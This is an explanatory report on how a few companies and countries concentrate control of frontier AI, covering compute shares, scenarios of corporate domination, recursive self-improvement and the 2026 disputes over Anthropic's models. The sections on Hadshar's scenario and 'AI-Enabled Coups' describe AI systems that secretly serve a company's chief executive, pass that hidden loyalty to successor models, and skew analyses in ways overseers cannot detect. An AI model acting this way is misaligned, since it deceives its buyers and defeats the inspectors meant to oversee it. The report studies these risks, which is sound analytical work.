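# Corporate concentration of AI power and national mastery of AI as a defence

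## Who controls advanced AI and what domination through it would mean

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. A partly different handful owns most of the hardware those systems run on. Governments elsewhere increasingly treat this concentration as a matter of national independence as well as competition. Three claims recur in the debate: that AI companies could come to dominate countries, or even the world; that a country could not escape this by refusing to build or use AI; and that a country might protect itself by mastering the technology.

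How plausible these claims are depends a good deal on what "mastery" and "domination" mean. Mastery could be the ability to build, run, adapt or test an AI system, or to secure access to somebody else's on one's own terms, and a country can have some of these abilities without the others. Domination is even vaguer. It could cover things as different as a company tripling its prices, getting a tax law withdrawn, or governing.

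### The AI stack

A labour ministry might use an American developer's AI model, run by an American cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet), to summarise benefit claims and draft replies to citizens. Officials would see only a program with a text box, but it relies on a series of layers, called the AI stack, each of which depends on the ones below. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the stack into 14 layers and 137 elements, but six broad layers are enough to follow the ministry's request.

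| Layer | What it is for the ministry | How someone could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The program in which officials type | The vendor ends the contract or drops the product |
| Model | The developer's system, which the ministry reaches over the internet | The developer closes the account, withdraws the model or changes how it works |
| Data | Case files that the ministry stores with the cloud provider | The provider locks the account, or the files prove hard to move |
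| Data centre | The cloud provider's buildings and servers | The provider suspends service, even if the developer objects |
| Chips | The specialised processors in those servers | A government refuses export licences for new chips |
| Energy | Electricity for the data centre | Power runs short, or local authorities favour other users |

The model layer starts with training, which the developer completed before the ministry signed up. The developer ran huge amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs were good. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power, or compute, can run the model. Running it is called inference, and it happens every time an official sends text to the model. The text travels to a data centre, where chips use the weights to calculate an answer and send it back. The ministry never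 holds the weights. It buys answers one at a time through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another.

This is why the model layer is the quickest place to cut the ministry off. The developer can do it remotely and immediately. It can also disrupt services unintentionally. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, which left hundreds of dependent applications facing costly migrations.

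A cut-off at the chip layer works slowly. Installed chips keep running, so the ministry would feel the loss only when demand grew or hardware wore out. But there are very few alternative suppliers. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, notes that AI hardware depends on Nvidia in the United States for design, ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. Each is a chokepoint, a point in the supply chain with so few actors that they can cut others off. The United States is dependent too, since the chips its companies design depend on factories and machines abroad.

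The ministry could instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, train it further on its own case files at low cost, and run it on its own servers. No foreign company could then switch the model off remotely. But the servers would still need chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 184 government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds Nvidia processors in 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects it tracks. It concludes that a national data centre moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

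A country also doesn't necessarily control the parts of the stack located on its territory. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, and production on Swiss territory to one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. A government has some power over a foreign-owned factory on its territory and over a domestic firm that produces abroad, but the kind of power differs, and neither guarantees that the government gets its way.

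### How concentrated is it?

CNAS puts 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China. The figure comes from a May 2025 count of chip clusters by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, which found about three-quarters of total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It rests on a small sample, since the clusters behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* made up an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Epoch thought the overall distribution was representative, but it now marks the dataset as deprecated. The Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because much of China's infrastructure is opaque.

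Epoch AI's newer method tracks chips through customs records. On that basis, its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two countries' combined share is 82 per cent rather than 90, but the American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch's figure for the American share in the first half of 2026 as 78 per cent. The same article gives China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but China relies more on weaker chips, so its share of computing power is much lower.

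Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese customers together own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8 per cent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s this year, including a million through foreign clouds.

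Ownership of AI hardware also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. This matters for the first claim, because those cloud companies could in principle cut off a developer, much as the developer could cut off the ministry. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by five leading American developers at the end of 2025. The world had perhaps 16 million in operation, on the reference estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most AI compute therefore had other uses, such as running smaller models or choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share, though. In an illustrative calculation, the two would use about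 80 per cent within five years if they kept outgrowing the industry by a third each year.

American and Chinese companies also make virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to CNAS, which bases this on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures that put the best American model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one at 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. However, votes on everyday answers are a poor guide to the abilities a defence ministry would worry about. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment in which Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks. TIME puts the average Chinese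 lag at seven months. Leaderboards also cannot rank models that developers keep for internal use.

Money is more lopsided, although by how much depends on what one counts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own plans for capital spending in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
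| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending is on things other than AI. The total also leaves out important companies such as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in such figures because the rent they pay goes towards other companies' data centres. Planned amounts can also change, as when Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Spending on this scale has also made the companies more dependent on investors. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they generated in the third quarter.

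Private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That is a ratio of 23 to one, but the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Goldman Sachs, cited by Heffernan, projects capital spending of $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for the main Chinese ones, or about seven and a half to one. The second ratio is probably the better guide to how much hardware each side is buying. On either measure, both countries are far ahead of any middle power, meaning a state with real economic weight but no frontier developer of its own.

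### What domination could mean

These figures all measure who holds resources. Domination requires more than resources, and some kinds require much more than others.

Market power is the mildest and best-documented kind. A company with market power can raise prices, change terms or favour its own products, because customers would lose more by leaving than by staying. The Brookings commentary on open intelligence reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and that closed models account for roughly 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue even though open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. It attributes this to lock-in, as developers build on one provider's features and then find it expensive to move. A supplier with market power can charge the labour ministry more and give it less say over the product.

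Political leverage is the ability to make a government adopt or drop a policy. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal suggests that a company in a dispute over taxation or content moderation could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models. He cites no instance of an AI company doing this on its own initiative. He also expects companies to be able to set technical and safety standards that pre-empt regulation. More ordinary forms of influence are better documented. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, published in early 2024, Myers West, a former adviser to the US competition regulator, argues that the large technology firms have more economic power than many nations and have shown they are willing to use it to keep regulation from disturbing their business.

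Whether an AI company can use its market power as leverage seems to depend mostly on how long its customers would need to switch. For a ministry that uses the company's model to pay benefits, a threat to cut it off is a nuisance if it can move to another model in a week, but ministers have a reason to give way if payments would stop for months.

Outright rule would mean that a company governs, or imposes its will on governments by means they cannot resist. This scenario depends on AI that does not yet exist, so the evidence for it is of a different kind. Segal's version requires superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, which a company could use to mount cyberattacks, sway politics or design new weapons in order to seize power. He notes that many leaders of frontier companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers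 are more sceptical. Today's shares of chips and revenue can't settle that disagreement, but they do indicate who would be best placed if superintelligence arrived that soon.

### Who would be doing it

The ministry's supplier might cut it off for commercial reasons or under government orders. Every AI company has a host state, the state under whose law it operates and which can compel it. In June 2026, for example, a US directive obliged Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The two cases look the same to the ministry but call for different remedies. A company acting for itself has customers to keep and contracts to honour, so the ministry can negotiate, sue or offer more money. These options don't help much when the company would like to keep serving the ministry but its host state forbids it.

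The host state can also act without going through an AI company. In 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. Its export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries produce with American technology. A state could use such powers to seek trade or defence concessions from another country, even if that country's AI suppliers had no dispute with it.

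Companies align with their host states to varying degrees. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command, even though the interests of firms and the state do not always overlap. In the United States, he says, it is unresolved who should govern AI. As an example, he notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Anthropic's model was supporting American military operations. A government that depends on an American company therefore has to consider both the company and the US government, whose aims may diverge. It has less reason to expect a Chinese company to resist the Chinese state.

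Because of these differences, a defence can work well against one actor and fail against another. If the labour ministry signs up with a second American provider, it gains sensible protection against price rises but little against Washington, because a single directive can bind both suppliers. Adding a Chinese supplier would spread that risk but would expose the ministry to a second host state. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer cannot shut off that model, even under government order. The host state can still refuse to license new chips, and the ministry may fall behind as companies develop newer models without publishing the weights.

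An alliance with the host state has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It may bring chips, early access and a sympathetic hearing for complaints about a supplier, but it leaves the country more exposed if relations worsen. If a company tried to rule outright, the host state might be the only actor with the legal and physical means to stop it, and the ministry's local copy of an older model would be of little use. Other countries therefore have some interest in Washington keeping firm control over American AI companies, although it can use that control to cut off those countries' access.

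## The argument that an AI company could dominate the world

In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar explains in detail how an AI company could come to rule, partly through a story about invented companies. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how very advanced AI might change society, and she wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that offers career advice.

In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Competitors, including Chinese ones, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake, so it puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine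 seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, but the council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. The AI behind those models skews the results in Apex's favour, in ways that less advanced systems can't detect. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and the executives could dictate terms to foreign governments if they needed to.

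Hadshar says that events could take many other courses. Her argument rests on four premises:

1. AI comes to do most or all of the work that people now do for pay.
2. A small group that controls enough AI can therefore carry out huge projects without the consent of many other people.
3. One developer gains a large lead over the others, most likely by being the first to automate AI research.
4. The developer's executives turn that lead into wealth, and then into control over political decisions.

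Labour matters here because ordinary people can withhold it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and any of them could quit, leak or strike. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that even a billionaire can turn money into labour only slowly. Employers have to find willing people with the right skills, organisations get unwieldy beyond a certain size, and new workers take decades to raise. Somebody with enough compute could instead make more copies of an AI worker.

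No one knows when this might happen. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, their estimated date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The 69-year gap between their answers to two such similar questions suggests that they had no settled view.

Hadshar doesn't expect political control to look much like a coup. Elections might continue, but parties would choose candidates with the help of AI from big technology companies, and the candidates would compete over handouts to people without jobs. A small group would settle foreign policy and investment out of public view. She compares a government that relies on revenue from AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' work and often treats them worse. Norway is the obvious counterexample, perhaps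 because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it depends on oil less. Hadshar puts oil's share of revenue at roughly 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If Norway's lower dependence explains the difference, good institutions might not protect a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more direct route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A developer could build AI systems that appear to serve their buyers but secretly serve the developer's chief executive. Because AI systems help to build their successors, each generation could pass on this loyalty. If governments and armed forces bought the systems, they would be using AI loyal to the executive. Inspectors might struggle to find a secret loyalty, especially if only the company's own AI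 was good enough to examine its systems. Hadshar writes only that this may become possible. Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly, which should give inspectors time. But she worries that slow buyers get little practice at vetting AI and might rush to adopt it when a rival pulls ahead. She also points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

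A company or country would have to become extraordinarily rich before it could ignore everybody else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether one could become that rich peacefully, through economic growth alone.

An economy can currently turn its output into machines quite quickly, but not into workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work, would change this if it came with capable robots. The economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

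His charts use the solution of a simple equation, in which Y is output and a is a constant:

dY/dt = aY²

Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY, so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast. Starting from Y₀, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

This goes to infinity at time 1/(aY₀). No real economy can do that, so the equation can describe only part of an economy's growth.

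To illustrate with numbers that are not Davidson's, two economies might start at sizes 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other. The larger one would reach infinite size at time 1/(60a). At 90 per cent of that time, it would have grown to 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600. The smaller one would be only 60 per cent of the way to the time at which it reaches infinite size, so it would have grown to 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

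| Share of the time to the leader's blow-up | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If the leader's growth started at 3 per cent a year, it would reach the 90 per cent row after 30 years. By then the leader would be growing at 30 per cent a year and the follower at 5 per cent. The leader's output would be doubling every couple of years or so, which is about as fast as Davidson says one country would need to grow before it could produce the vast majority of the world's output.

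Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's share stays constant. A leader that starts with 60 per cent still has 60 per cent when it reaches 600 and the follower reaches 400.

The result also fails if the two economies trade extensively. Growth then depends on their combined output, so both grow at the same rate and the leader again stays at 60 per cent. If the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, closed itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country seeking dominance this way therefore needs more than half of world output, and it does better if the others are divided. If the follower in the illustration were split into two closed economies of 20 each, their combined output would be only 57 by the time the leader would have reached 90 per cent against a single follower, and the leader would have 91 per cent instead.

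Davidson thinks that the United States could plausibly produce more than half of world output if it leads on AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the US share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but such a bloc might split. Once 51 out of 100 equal members had outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this.

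No country can make everything it needs either, least of all advanced chips. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept that if its output were doubling every year or faster, since growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson is less sure how the spread of technology would affect the outcome. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. Copying is common in AI too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take robots apart to learn how they work. To stop this copying, a government would have to block many sales that its own companies were competing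 to make. Davidson also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. In the illustration, perfect copying would let the follower grow as fast as the leader, so the leader's share would stop changing.

However, copying has to keep up with discovery. Suppose that AI speeds up research a hundredfold in one country, while engineers elsewhere still need a year to work out how to copy a new product. Their version would be obsolete before they could sell it. If they could build or rent AI that was nearly as good as the leader's, they would copy faster too. Much therefore depends on whether the leader sells access to its best systems.

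Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, other countries might catch up once the leader ran out of things to discover, unless it had used its lead to claim resources that nobody could copy, such as those in space.

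### From a country to a company

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. To get one, it might automate AI research before its rivals and then buy most of the world's AI compute, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. The monopoly would give it control of almost all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality. But production also requires factories, machines and vehicles, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth of physical capital. Davidson reckons that the company would need to acquire more than that before a rival caught up.

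The company couldn't buy that much, so its machines would have to build more machines. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months to expand it. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. But he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate it would reach less than $1.7 trillion. Even the initial $1 trillion is more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

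Davidson later added that he had measured from too early a point, when the company first reached AGI. It would have much more powerful AI by the end of an intelligence explosion, so its machines might double faster than he had assumed. He calls the whole scenario plausible but unlikely. One advantage a company has over a country is that it can decide as a single body what to sell and refuse deals that would help others catch up.

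Today's AI companies are tiny by comparison. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cites unnamed sources for its figure of nearly $70 billion. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reports a run rate above $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $70 billion is about 0.06 per cent of it. Four doublings would bring that revenue to $1.12 trillion, just short of the 1 per cent that, according to Hadshar, no company has yet earned. Reaching half of world output would take nearly ten doublings, even if world output did not grow.

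Four doublings may not take long. Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. That is nearly two doublings, and the Axios figure implies nearly two more since. At that pace OpenAI would reach 1 per cent within three years.

But these numbers are a poor basis for extrapolation. Nobody outside the companies has audited them. A run rate scales up sales from a short recent period to a full year, so it depends on customers staying. Revenue also overstates output, because world output counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. The rent OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing power counts towards the cloud companies' output, so the AI developers' own contribution to the world economy must be well below their revenue.

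### Does AI research feed on itself yet?

A runaway lead depends on AI speeding up AI research, and economists have started to estimate how strong this effect is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the effect would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.

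Their test uses an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. When algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, developers can train an equally good model with about 1 per cent less computing power. If this makes further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate rises. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential, and if less, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero. Davidson's equation passes this test easily because output is squared in it, which gives an elasticity of 2.

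Cunningham and colleagues break the AI loop into three links: how much progress developers get from extra research effort, how much that effort increases as AI improves, and how much AI improves as algorithms become more efficient. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, which has to exceed 1.

To quantify this, they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point, according to a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. On those figures, the loop is about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be, although they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

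The estimate could easily be wrong. In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say it was meant as a first draft. They also say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Bottlenecks may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers might therefore still have too few chips to test their ideas promptly. AI could also speed up only some parts of the work, in which case progress would spurt and soon stall. For instance, if the software that runs on AI chips is already 50 per cent efficient, AI could at most double its efficiency.

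Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether an idea works, without getting much better at running a hospital or a mine. The developer would then have a large lead in AI research but a much smaller one in the wider economy, which the company in Davidson's argument needs.

Believers in the scenario can point to a second, financial feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can work for a single firm, and they consider it obvious that it already does. A company might therefore pull ahead even if its AI were not yet speeding up its own research.

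It may also be hard to tell when an AI industry has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that compound across generations of AI. In the paper's model, an industry could enter this state before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be rapid without it. The visible pace of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

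AI developers report that their research work is changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from people writing code by hand, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes overall. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 35 per cent faster. The speed-up would become very large only as the human share approached zero.

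METR has tried a more direct test, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or some $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest so far. People had already optimised that record heavily, so the easy gains had probably gone.

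If the loop stays weak, only some routes to domination disappear. Hadshar accepts that a company would need a very large intelligence explosion to build a robot army in secret, and probably a large one to outgrow the rest of the world. But she thinks AI could concentrate power without an intelligence explosion. Over decades, a government could come to depend on AI companies for its revenue, and a head of state could install personally loyal AI from several competing suppliers.

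### How long does a lead last?

So far, no developer has kept the lead for long. By Epoch AI's count, the lead on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Customers who dislike the leader's terms can usually find something almost as good elsewhere, and a company that expects to lose its lead in two months can't make very ambitious plans for using it. Davidson's illustration, by contrast, gives the company nine months after it acquires its first trillion dollars of capital.

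But Hadshar's argument is about what would happen if AI research sped up. If progress were ten times faster than today, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. The leading company might use that time to buy compute or undermine its rivals, and keep its lead permanently. Like any leaderboard, the index also misses models that developers keep for internal use.

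These are reasons to doubt that the turnover will continue indefinitely, but the first company to automate research could still lose its lead. Its rivals could begin their own intelligence explosions, as they do in Hadshar's story, and would catch up if the leader's progress slowed. If the leader's explosion ended quickly, the company might lose its lead before using it to build factories or gain political influence.

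Hadshar argues that even if several evenly matched AI companies competed, power could still rest with a small group of executives and officials. A foreign government could bargain with these companies as long as they competed for its business. It would have less bargaining power if they coordinated their terms or if a single government controlled them all.

### The state above the company

Even a company with a large and lasting lead would have a home government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares the organisations that might become a de facto world government by developing AGI first, and finds a private company the least likely. The company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it becomes dangerously powerful. The US government has already used milder powers, as in its June 2026 directive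 to Anthropic.

Those who take the scenario seriously reply that hard power helps only if the government uses it in time. In a large enough intelligence explosion, the leading project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build its own army, or disarm everybody else without bloodshed. Forethought admits that this is speculative and says the danger depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues, and how much the project can do without outsiders. The leading developers currently need outsiders for most of the AI stack, so a government can intervene at several points outside the company.

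Hadshar worries more that officials wouldn't realise what was happening. In her story, Apex joins a government council and supplies the information the council relies on, without ever fighting the government. Almost everyone would have an interest in stopping such a company, including rival billionaires, who have money and influence to protect. When her interviewer raised this, Hadshar answered that people often fail to act on their interests. A possible war or mass unemployment might seem more urgent, the company's dealings might look like ordinary lobbying, and some of the people who could resist might accept a share of the profits instead. Her answer is a stronger reason to avoid complacency than to expect governments to fail. The US government already treats frontier AI as a security matter, which makes it harder for a company to escape its attention.

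Greater wealth also doesn't guarantee control over other countries. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Complete domination would require turning an economic lead into a technological lead large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. That could happen if growth became as fast as Davidson imagines. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a company or its host state could dominate them with a much smaller lead.

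Forethought expects that if a private company came close to AGI first, its government would step in anyway and hastily create a government-led project. That project would not face the constraints that hold back a company. Other countries would then have to threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain to get access to the AI.

### The East India Company

Companies have ruled countries before. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, compares AI developers with the British East India Company in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. The company received its charter in 1600 and went on to mint coins, levy taxes and run courts. Its army of some 260,000 men was about twice the size of Britain's, and the soldiers swore their oath to the company instead of the crown. In 1765 it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it increased them during the famine of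 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no territory, courts, power to tax or soldiers sworn to them. Mukunda suggests that drones might make a large army unnecessary, but his examples are of companies working for a state, such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon for up to $200 million. Distance also protected the East India Company, since a letter from London took months to reach Bengal. The leading American AI developers have their offices, staff and much of their computing power within easy reach of American courts and police.

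The political comparison is closer. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held East India Company stock or drew the company's pay. Mukunda compares this with a recent congressional primary in New York, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money didn't buy the result. He thinks the spending may still have made politicians somewhat afraid, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes.

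Mukunda's claim that the East India Company answered only to its shareholders is too strong for its later history. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, put its government of India under a board of ministers in 1784 and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its lands and army. The state could overrule the company whenever it chose, yet it let the company rule in India for about a century.

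The East India Company was never a serious threat to Britain. It dominated people who had no say in the British Parliament and whose own rulers it could defeat or buy off. A country that worries about a foreign AI company today is more like Bengal than Britain, although it starts with much more control over its territory than Bengal had. When Parliament removed the company from power, the British crown took over and governed India until independence in 1947.

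## The 2026 disputes over who may use Anthropic's strongest models

In the first half of 2026 the Pentagon, Anthropic and the US Commerce Department each, in turn, decided who could use Anthropic's models. These decisions are some of the best evidence on how much a frontier developer controls access to its own AI, and how much its host state controls the developer.

### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

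The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and refused to agree without them. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the designation required the armed forces to stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts.

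Other customers in the United States and abroad kept their access. The Pentagon was acting mainly as a buyer, although unlike ordinary buyers it could tell its other suppliers which software to avoid. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), published in July, expected a resolution in late summer or autumn.

The US government could punish Anthropic, but it didn't get the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept its two exceptions and lost government business, while the Pentagon had to do without a model it had been using in military operations.

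### Anthropic chooses its partners

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company reported that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. People with early access to such a model can fix their own systems before attackers find the flaws, or break into other people's systems.

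Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their own vulnerabilities first. The scheme began with a few dozen technology companies and security firms, and the US government. By June it covered 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

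Anthropic made this choice on its own authority as the model's owner, so a private company was in effect deciding which countries' infrastructure operators got a head start on hackers. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reposted Axios report, the European Commission was among those still hoping to get Mythos through Glasswing at the beginning of July. The Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber at the time, so Anthropic's power to ration access had some limits.

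The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warns that less friendly companies could later follow the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

### The directive of 12 June

The US government was also taking more interest in these models. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release.

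A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

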